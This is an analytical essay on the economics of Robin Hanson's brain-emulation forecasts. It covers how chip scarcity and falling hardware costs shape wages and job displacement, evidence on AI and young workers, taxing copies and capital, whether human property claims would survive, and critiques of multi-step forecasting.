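At first there won't be enough chips for emulations to replace many workers. The world's AI chips at the end of 2026 equal roughly 40 million H100s. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, they could host 2,000 emulations if nobody used them for anything else. Each would do the work of about 11 people, so together they could replace 22,000 workers, fewer than 2% of the number of lawyers in the United States. For emulations to do the work of a tenth of the world's 3.5 billion workers, the stock of chips would have to double 14 times. While chips are scarce, employers will bid up the rent, and the chips will go to the jobs where an hour of work is worth most. The shortage therefore slows displacement and makes it follow the order of pay more closely, from highest to lowest.

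Copies can learn new trades, so a shortage of scans matters less. Learning on the job is a bigger obstacle, since most of the first emulations' colleagues will be human. Suppose a claims clerk needs three months to learn how an insurer works. If one insurer has 5,000 identical posts, one emulation can do the learning and 5,000 copies can start the next day. But an emulation has to spend three months at each firm if the posts are spread over 5,000 small ones.

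Customers might prefer human workers. In the 2000 online discussion, Robert Bradbury suggested that environmentalists could persuade the public that services from real people are better. Hanson replied that no campaign would stop employers from switching when a person costs $50,000 a year and an emulation $500. The gap will be much smaller at first, but even then a preference for people won't delay the switch for long. If running costs halve every 1.6 years, the delay is about five months when customers will pay 20% more for a human, and 1.6 years when they will pay double.

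Governments could delay displacement for longer by banning emulation or copying, if every country joined in. Hanson argues that a delay makes the eventual change more sudden, because computers keep getting cheaper. If every government banned emulated labor for eight years from year zero of the table, the running cost would fall to about $6 an hour during the ban. When the ban ended, the lawyer, the specialist and the clerk would all become replaceable on the same day, and the janitor six months later. Hanson adds that a delay would widen the lead of the first people scanned, since cheaper hardware would let them run faster and gain more experience before others caught up. He doesn't count the benefit of eight years' warning, which would give workers time to acquire assets.

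### A border that moves up the ranking of jobs

Hanson's 2001 ranking of jobs by human advantage, used earlier to divide work between emulations and AI, can also show how machines gradually displace people. A job's human advantage is the number of machines needed to match one person at it. Machines do the jobs below some border in the ranking, and people do the jobs above it. At the border, hiring a person costs the same as using the machines that would replace them. As machines get cheaper, the border moves up and machines take over jobs with a higher human advantage.

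Every job earns an equal share of what the economy pays for work, so

human wage = output per person × share of output paid for work × fraction of jobs people still do

Wages can rise before they fall. If output per person grows by 2% in a year while the fraction of jobs people do falls from 95% to 94.5%, wages rise by 1.5%, because each worker gains more from a richer economy than they lose to machines. With the same growth, wages fall by 14% if the fraction drops from 50% to 42%.

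Since people and machines cost the same in the border job, it is also true that

human wage = human advantage in the border job × yearly cost of a machine

In Hanson's example, the human advantage is three times as large in the 75th percentile job as in the 25th, and computer prices halve every two years. If the border moves from the 25th percentile to the 75th in four years, the human advantage in the border job triples and a machine costs a quarter as much, so the wage falls to 3 × 1/4, or 75%, of its old level. People then do only a third as many jobs. For the wage to be 75% of its old level, output per person must have grown 22% a year, to 2.25 times what it was.

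Hanson gives only the case in the top row of the next table. The other rows use the same two equations.

| Yearly growth of output per person | Computer prices halve every | Ratio of human advantage, 75th to 25th percentile | Years for machines to go from 25% to 75% of jobs | Change in human wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2 years | 3 | 4.0 | −25% |
| 2% | 2 years | 3 | 6.0 | −62% |
| 2% | 4 years | 3 | 11.4 | −58% |
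| 2% | 2 years | 10 | 9.3 | −60% |
| 41% | 2 years | 3 | 3.2 | none |

Slower progress in computing or larger differences between jobs give workers more time but hardly reduce the loss. People end up with a third of their former share of output, so output per person has to triple to make up for it, and the change in wages depends mainly on growth. A forecaster who accepts rapid displacement but doubts that growth will speed up, perhaps because of weak links, should expect the worst outcome for wages.

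Wages in the last few human jobs depend on whether people's advantage over machines has an upper limit. If it does, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If the advantage rises steeply enough toward the jobs where it is greatest, wages could keep rising even with few jobs left for people. Emulations with good bodies would cap this advantage, except in jobs that law or customers reserve for people.

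The model has no unemployment. Anyone who loses a job to a machine moves at once to a job above the border and accepts the lower wage. Real workers would need time to retrain, so some would lose all their pay for a while instead of a quarter of it.

### Four scenarios for wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a limit that rises over time. Labor stays scarce as long as there is more capital for each automated task than workers for each remaining one. Once that stops being true, people compete with machines for the same tasks, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital.

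The simulations start with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per worker. If capital stayed at that level, wages would be 17% below their starting point once machines could do 70% of tasks and 64% below it at 82%, after which they would stop falling. But automation also makes investment more profitable, and extra capital raises the value of the work people still do. Wages therefore depend on whether investors add capital faster than machines take over tasks.

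| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | many tasks at first, then a long tail of harder ones | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

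In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages collapse and then stay flat at 36% of their starting level under the paper's parameters, while output grows by 18% a year. In Hanson's model, wages would keep falling because computers keep getting cheaper relative to everything else. Korinek and Suh's model has no such decline in the price of capital.

Each scenario corresponds to a different way emulations could arrive. If the first emulation costs $40,000 an hour and emulations take more than a decade to get cheap, the change will look like the baseline AGI scenario. If brain science is the last obstacle and chips are already cheap, it will look more like the aggressive one. Emulations without good bodies could cause a bout of automation. They would take over desk work, displaced office workers would crowd into physical jobs, and wages would recover only after investors had built enough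 equipment for everyone.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that wages may fall if automation goes too fast, even if machines never take over every task. A shortage of natural resources makes a fall in wages more likely. When Korinek and Suh add to their business-as-usual scenario a fixed input, such as minerals, with a 10% share of output, wages peak after about ten years, and labor is no longer scarce after 25. They also find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of output.

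### What AI has done to young workers so far

The effects of ordinary AI on employment offer a partial comparison. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used ADP payroll records. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others, a gap of 19%, up from 15% in the July 2025 data. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job loss.

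The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little change in base pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the difference in trends began before generative AI was widely used.

Evidence from other countries is also mixed. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations, though total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the French effect at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people. In Canada, Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally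 grew through December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure. MoneySense reported the conclusion of a newer Statistics Canada study under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work, though workers in those occupations haven't lost or left their jobs more often than others.

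If displacement by emulations began the same way, it would show up in hiring well before it showed up in layoffs or wages. But different workers might be displaced first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment rose in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. This pattern makes sense for language models, which learn mostly from text. An emulation of a 50-year-old surgeon would also have the surgeon's practical knowledge, so experience would no longer protect workers from displacement.

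### Two households

Falling wages don't have to make people poor, because the machines' earnings go to whoever owns them. Hanson's example can illustrate how income shifts from workers to owners. Suppose 80% of output pays for work, whether people or machines do it. When people do 75% of the jobs, workers receive 60% of all income and owners of capital receive the other 40%. If people's share of the jobs falls to 25%, workers' share of income falls to 20% and owners' share rises to 80%.

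Both households in the next table start with wages of $60,000. One owns nothing. The other owns an average share of every kind of capital, including the machines that replace workers, and reinvests enough to keep that share.

| | At the start | After 4 years of 22% growth | After 6 years of 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages only | $60,000 | $45,000 | $22,500 |
| Wages and an average share of capital | $100,000 | $225,000 | $112,600 |

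The household that owns capital comes out ahead in both cases, though it can't spend all its income because it has to keep buying new machines and factories to maintain its share. Someone with a smaller holding could gain or lose depending on growth. To avoid a loss in the fast case, a household on these wages needs about $4,300 a year from capital at the start, which takes $86,000 in assets at a 5% return. In the slow case, it needs about $30,000 a year, or $600,000 in assets.

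A household also has to own assets that hold their value when emulations take over work. If the second household's $40,000 came entirely from a share in a law firm that emulations put out of business, it would end up no better off than the first.

Commenters on Caplan's 2011 post objected to his forecast that people would live well on their land and capital. One wrote that wages would probably fall below what a human needs to live on, and that most people have no land or robots and couldn't get any. Another expected exorbitant land rents, since people need space to live in even if food becomes cheap. In the slow case, if the household without assets pays $15,000 a year in rent and that rent doubles, its whole income won't cover it.

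Fast growth could quickly turn small investments into large ones. Hanson expects interest rates to rise along with the speed of emulations, if faster emulations also build wealth faster. This would give people living at human speed a strong reason to save. If output doubled every year and investments kept pace, $1,000 would grow to about $1 million in ten years. But a household has to buy the $1,000 of assets while it still has wages to save from, or somebody has to give it the money.

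### Insuring against the loss of wages

In 1994, Hanson advised people who might live to see emulations to diversify through mutual funds, real estate and other assets, and to save more if they couldn't diversify. If most people owned a similar mix of all assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, they would receive income from the loan payments as their wages fell, and could stop working and still get richer.

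Most people's largest asset is their future pay, which they can't easily sell. Hanson suggests letting them trade fractions of it for shares in mutual funds. This would work as insurance, because if wages collapsed, the funds would bear part of the loss and workers would own part of whatever replaced them.

A 30-year-old who expects to earn $60,000 a year for 30 years could insure against losing those wages by selling a fifth of them to investors. At 5% interest, $12,000 a year for 30 years is worth about $184,000 today. If investors come to think there is an even chance that wages will vanish after ten years, they will pay only about $139,000. The insurance gets more expensive as the danger becomes clearer, so workers need to buy it early, when most of them see little reason to.

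Somebody who has sold much of their future pay has less reason to work hard. An ordinary insurer expects only a few customers to claim at a time, so it would go bankrupt if everyone lost their wages at once, unless it held assets that emulations made more valuable. Hanson also points out that tax laws encourage people to put too much of their wealth into a house. He adds that people who could diversify may choose not to, and may later demand that politicians make up their losses.

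### Taxing copies and capital

If voters insist on action, Hanson would rather governments tax emulations and their copies than ban them, and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. Unlike a ban, a tax raises money and leaves most of the gain in place. The next table uses the earlier example of a billion copies working at $20 an hour, with other inputs fixed. It assumes each copy works 12 hours a day and governments divide the revenue equally among 8.2 billion people.

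| Tax per hour of emulated work | Copies | Output, relative to no tax | Yearly payment to each human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion | 100% | none |
| $2 | 826 million | 91% | $880 |
| $5 | 640 million | 80% | $1,700 |
| $20 | 250 million | 50% | $2,700 |

Raising the tax from $2 to $20 only triples the payment, and it eliminates another 41% of output. Revenue falls if the tax rises above $20. Even the highest payment wouldn't support a household in a rich country.

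A tax on income from capital and land would do less damage to employment among emulations, because it would not make copies more expensive to employ. That income is the other half of output in this example, and a 10% tax on it would raise enough to pay each human about $1,070 a year. But owners might save less, which would reduce investment and slow growth. They might also move their hardware to a country with lower taxes.

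Land and minerals are safer to tax because owners can't move them or produce less of them. If their owners received 10% of output, as in Korinek and Suh's example, taxing half that income would raise the same $1,070. This tax would become a much better source of revenue if scarcity raised land's share of income.

Hanson concedes that political systems have often failed to find deals that benefit everyone, partly because it is hard to identify the losers. He also notes that, if each copy is counted as a person, a tax on emulations takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich. The emulations, a fast-growing population of poor workers, might not accept that indefinitely.

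### Whether owners would keep their claims

All of these plans require emulations to keep paying interest, rent, dividends or taxes to people. Hanson compares the fear that emulations will take over to worrying that our children will refuse to repay their student loans, or that short people will kill all the tall people tonight. Many groups in a society could seize power if they coordinated, but revolts are rare because anyone who joins one could be in the next group to lose everything, and because people in different groups depend on each other.

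He finds that violence is more common between groups that live apart. To keep the peace, he recommends letting emulations live and work among people and trade through the same institutions. He warns against banishing them, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

His later forecasts make that advice hard to follow. Most of the space in his emulation cities would be toxic to humans, and a typical emulation would live through almost three years in a human day. At that speed, emulations would experience 10,000 years before a ten-year bond came due, and few property rights have survived for even a tenth of that time.

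Human owners would still have some protection. Emulations who lend money, own shares or live in retirement would need the same courts that enforce human claims, so seizing human property would put their own savings at risk. Once humans held only a small share of total wealth, each emulation would also gain very little by seizing it.

People's share of wealth would probably shrink even if no one seized their property or broke a contract with them. Hanson tells those who don't want to be copied many times to expect their descendants to hold a declining fraction of total wealth. If human wealth grows five percentage points a year more slowly than emulations' wealth, the human share, once small, halves about every 14 years. That hardly matters if the emulation era lasts a year or two, as Hanson expects. If growth is slower and the era lasts for decades, people could lose most of their share.

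## Auditing a whole forecast

The table tests the forecasts that wages settle near the cost of running an emulation, output doubles at least every two years, firms put copied teams under fast managers, most emulations live in a few dense cities, and people lose most jobs to machines. These forecasts rest on six main assumptions. We can audit the forecasts by supposing that one assumption is false and the other five are true, then working out which forecasts still follow.

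| Assumption, and how it fails | Wages | Growth | Firms | Cities | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap running: an emulation always costs more than a professional | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Free copying: a worldwide cap keeps copies scarce | fails | fails | weaker | weaker | fails |
| Unmodified minds: engineers learn to redesign emulations | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds |
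| Competitive markets: a few owners control all the trained copies | fails | weaker | weaker | holds | weaker |
| Continuing demand: ordinary AI does the same work for less | fails | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| Expandable inputs: power, land or chips stay scarce | holds | fails | holds | weaker | weaker |

The wage forecast holds even if hardware is expensive, because it concerns the ratio of the wage to the cost of running an emulation. The growth and displacement forecasts hold even if emulations face competition from ordinary AI, because AI would also cause both. Events have weakened the assumption of no such competition more than any other, but growth and displacement, the two forecasts that matter most to biological humans, depend on it least.

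### Multiplying the odds

Suppose a forecast takes ten steps and each is 80% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 31 steps, the chance drops below one in a thousand. Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast that low, according to Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*.

*Read the Sequences*, a collection of essays on reasoning, explains that an extra detail can make a scenario sound more plausible while making it less probable, because people mistake how typical a story sounds for how probable it is. Hanson's pages on cooling pipes and swear words may make an emulation economy easier for readers to believe in, but each detail can only lower the probability of the whole forecast.

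Few uses of a forecast need every step to be right, though. If the wage forecast depends on four of the ten steps, it has a 41% chance of being right. And if someone makes ten forecasts at 80% each, eight will come true on average, whether or not they are independent. Hanson's own odds also don't require every step to be right. Scott Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex quotes him as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, those figures imply he gives them about a one-in-three chance of holding.

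Steps that share a cause are also more likely to succeed together. Suppose there is a 70% chance that governments mostly leave emulation alone, and that each step is 95% likely if they do and 45% likely if they don't. Each step is still 80% likely overall, but the chance that all ten succeed rises from 11% to 42%. Dependence can also lower the odds. For example, reversible computers would make energy a larger share of costs, which weakens the case for a few giant cities.

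Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, calls the misuse of such multiplication the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six hurdles with a 50% chance at each. By the time Trump had cleared four, this method implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets implied 74%. Yudkowsky thinks that people who multiply like this don't adjust the odds of later steps enough when they imagine the earlier ones succeeding, and that they often overlook other routes to the same result. They also give middling odds to every step, so a long enough list can make any outcome look very unlikely.

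Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he wanted to see more examples of the method's use before anyone called it a fallacy.

The first error is easy to make with emulations. A forecaster who imagines emulated lawyers on sale in several countries should also assume that regulators there have tolerated scanning and copying, which makes free copying much more likely in that world than it seems from ours.

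### The scenario as a baseline

Hanson thinks a scenario can be useful without being probable. In *Rah Simple Scenarios*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues for baselines that are easy to vary. Even if a major war is likely this century, an analyst may start from a future without one, because that makes it easier to work out what a war between India and Pakistan would change. Economists often start from competitive markets for the same reason. A commenter objected that any list of scenarios leaves out the surprises nobody thought of.

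His forecasts also depend on one another less than the book's length suggests. In its *Introduction*, he tells readers to skip around, since sections only rarely depend much on earlier ones. A mistake about city rents, for example, doesn't affect the wage forecast. But many forecasts share a few premises, so they tend to be right or wrong together, depending on whether those premises hold.

In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017) calls Hanson's book a rich baseline but notes that it treats variations only briefly, near the end. Baum also finds some of the extrapolation strained. For example, Hanson cites an article about the size of Amazon's data centers to support the claim that emulations will gain from crowding into cities. Baum thinks the passages on prediction markets, a longstanding interest of Hanson's, mostly promote their use today.

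Hanson defends detailed forecasting by its record, citing a 1967 book that was right about 80% of the time on computers and communication and 50% on other technology. Alexander replies that most such successes were simple estimates for 10 to 30 years ahead. The closest precedent he finds for forecasting a whole society is a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins, and he judges only 8 of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q, and Alexander sees the same reasoning in Hanson's assumption that competition will lead people to adopt the most efficient institutions.

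In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks critics to accept his premises, judge hundreds of his forecasts against standard academic theory, and rank his average accuracy against that of tenured social scientists given the same task. Caplan put him at the 20th percentile. Even a top rank would show only that Hanson had applied the theories well, because critics are asked to accept the scenario itself.

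Caplan judged 80% of the claims wrong in a sample of five pages from the book, chosen by a random number generator. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, he agrees that firms able to copy productive teams would displace weaker rivals, and that people without assets or help would probably starve. He rejects most of a page on how emulations see their own identity. He also accepts several claims as "very vague, but ok". Accepting such claims is a weakness of this kind of audit, because a vague forecast is hard to get wrong.

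### Applying findings about people to copies

Much of the book's reasoning is that emulations will do what people usually do in the same situation. On Econlib, Caplan objects that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, who may be nothing like most people.

Suppose 90% of people work better with regular breaks and 10% work better without them. A study of ordinary employees will find that breaks help. But an employer who wants a million copies of one worker can choose that worker from the 10%, so a forecast based on the study would wrongly include regular breaks in the copies' working day.

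Hanson answers that few of his forecasts depend on which personalities emulations have, within the normal human range. His examples include low wages from easy copying, delays in virtual meetings, cheaper training and the frequent use of short-task copies. He is right about most of these, since they follow from costs and physics. Short-task copies require people who are content to end when the task is done, but employers need to find only a few. The objection is much stronger against his forecasts about religion, marriage and friendship.

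### Coordination instead of competition

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* takes coordination more seriously as an alternative to competition. Bostrom considers how a world of many competing powers could become a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, even after emulations arrive. This could happen through an enforceable treaty, for example, or through large groups of copies with shared aims. A singleton could limit copying and keep incomes well above the cost of running an emulation.

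Hanson argues in his opening chapters that a government could stop selection from shaping the future only by controlling almost all reproduction worldwide, which is far beyond present abilities. Partial limits may not help even partly, because they select for whoever is best at evading them.

Evasion defeats a cap on copying sooner when the evaders multiply faster. Suppose a cap holds 99% of the population at a fixed size, while the other 1% evade it and double every month. The evaders outnumber everyone else in about seven months. If they double every year, it takes nearly seven years, which gives inspectors much longer to find them. A forecaster who rejects monthly doubling should therefore be less confident that copying will stay unrestricted.

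### Whether minds would stay human

Hanson assumes that engineers can make only a limited set of useful tweaks to an emulation. In his review of Hanson's book, Peter McCluskey lists the assumption that minds are hard to understand and re-engineer among the book's most uncertain. However, he finds it somewhat plausible that moderate changes, up to a doubling of IQ, would have little effect on the analysis.

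Alexander expects much larger changes. Stimulants already sharpen attention, and in an emulation an engineer could apply their effect to one brain region, with no body to harm and a backup in case of damage. Employers might control the reward centers of their workers' brains. Research would speed up because scientists could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of the same subject. He thinks emulations would end up so drugged and cut down that they no longer fell in love or took vacations.

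In *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replies that human traits exist because they were useful, so engineers would do better to repair and repurpose them than to remove them. Breaks raise output even in motivated workers, people whose minds wander notice hidden problems, and people who manage their relationships at work often outperform those who attend only to the task. Hanson expects emulations' inclinations toward art, sex or parenting to weaken before any major capacity is lost. He expects the longest-lasting features to include those that support social life and those that humans share with most mammals.

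Which of them is right probably depends on the job. Suppose a tweak stops a lawyer's mind from wandering, so that she drafts 2.2 contracts an hour instead of two, at $10 each. She earns an extra $2 an hour, but one additional $5,000 mistake every 2,500 hours would cancel that gain. A designer or a manager might lose more than $2 an hour from the tweak, and a clerk much less.

Hanson's reply is also weakest for the workers he expects to be most common. Friendships and office politics are useful over a career, but a copy made for a short task ends within hours. An employer could keep one whole, sociable original and trim only the copies.

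Trimming would cut costs directly. A commenter on Hanson's reply pointed out that no company would refuse an emulation that did the same work with 10% less processing. If running an emulation costs $10 an hour and it rests half the time, a 10% trim would cut the cost of an hour's work from $20 to $18. The researchers who found the trim could charge 5% of wages, and their version would still cost less than the original. In a trade that employs 10 million copies for 2,000 hours a year each, the fee would bring in about $19 billion annually.

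The next table assumes that cost falls in proportion to the size of the model and that the worker's output doesn't change.

| Share of the model removed | Cost of an hour's work | Years of falling chip prices with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | none |
| 10% | $18 | 0.2 |
| 50% | $10 | 1.6 |
| 90% | $2 | 5.3 |

Trimming even half of the model brings forward the date when emulations become cheap enough to replace people by only 1.6 years. Trimming matters far more when emulations compete with each other, because they use the same chips. Once half-sized lawyers work for $10 an hour, a whole one has to work 24 hours a day to pay for her hardware. Owners of whole emulations would have to trim them, subsidize them or find them work that needs a complete person.

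Partial emulations would push the wage floor down and might speed up growth, but they would undermine forecasts based on human fatigue, loyalty and teamwork. At some point they would stop being emulations. For example, a network cut from a lawyer's brain is closer to ordinary AI if it can draft contracts but has no childhood memories or desires. Bostrom describes a similar end point, in which workers hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules until there may be nobody left to enjoy what the economy produces.

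The length of the era also matters, because a longer era gives researchers more time to learn how to redesign minds. Hanson notes in his opening chapters that output doubled seven to ten times in each past era. If the emulation era lasts ten doublings at one a month, researchers who run at 1,000 times human speed have about 830 subjective years. At one doubling a year, which is closer to Binder's estimates, they have 10,000 such years. Slower growth therefore makes it harder to believe that the workforce would stay recognizably human for the whole era. Forecasts that depend on human psychology are safest for its first years.

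### What could be checked early

The first four tests in the table don't require a human emulation.

| Assumption or forecast | Measurement | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap running | Price of fast memory | It halves only every four years, so a $40,000 emulation takes 30 years to reach $200 |
| A few compartments per neuron are enough detail | Behavior of an emulated fly or fish in situations its builders never used | The model fails until it tracks molecules inside cells |
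| Skills survive scanning | Maze performance of an emulated mouse whose original knew the maze | It does no better than an emulation of an untrained mouse |
| Output can double in a year or two | Time an automated factory and its power supply take to build duplicates of both | Much more than two years |
| Unmodified minds | Job performance of emulations with parts removed | Half of the model can go with no loss |
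| Wages near the running cost | Ratio of pay to running cost in a trade with many copy families | It stays far above four although chips are available |
| Displacement | Hiring of people after emulated work becomes cheaper | Employers hire as many people as before five years later |
| Dense cities | Location of emulations that run at 1,000 times human speed | Owners scatter them wherever power is cheap |

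The mouse test matters most for the economics because it would show whether the first emulations could keep their originals' skills. Researchers could also remove parts of the same mouse's brain model and repeat the maze test, which would give an early hint about trimming.

Forecasters can already run a rough check on the wage forecast, because ordinary AI is as easy to copy as an emulation would be. Where several companies sell equally good programs, the price of an hour of AI work should fall toward the cost of the chips. If the price stays many times higher than that cost for years, competition among copies is probably weaker than Hanson assumes.

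Hanson points out that emulation needs cheap computers, good scans and accurate models of brain cells, and any of the three could be ready last. If computers are last, people will see the change coming and many groups can take part, but if cell models are last, the change will come with little warning and start with only a few groups. The earlier estimates suggest that hardware is likely to be ready slightly before the brain science, so progress on scans and cell models would be a better warning sign than chip prices.
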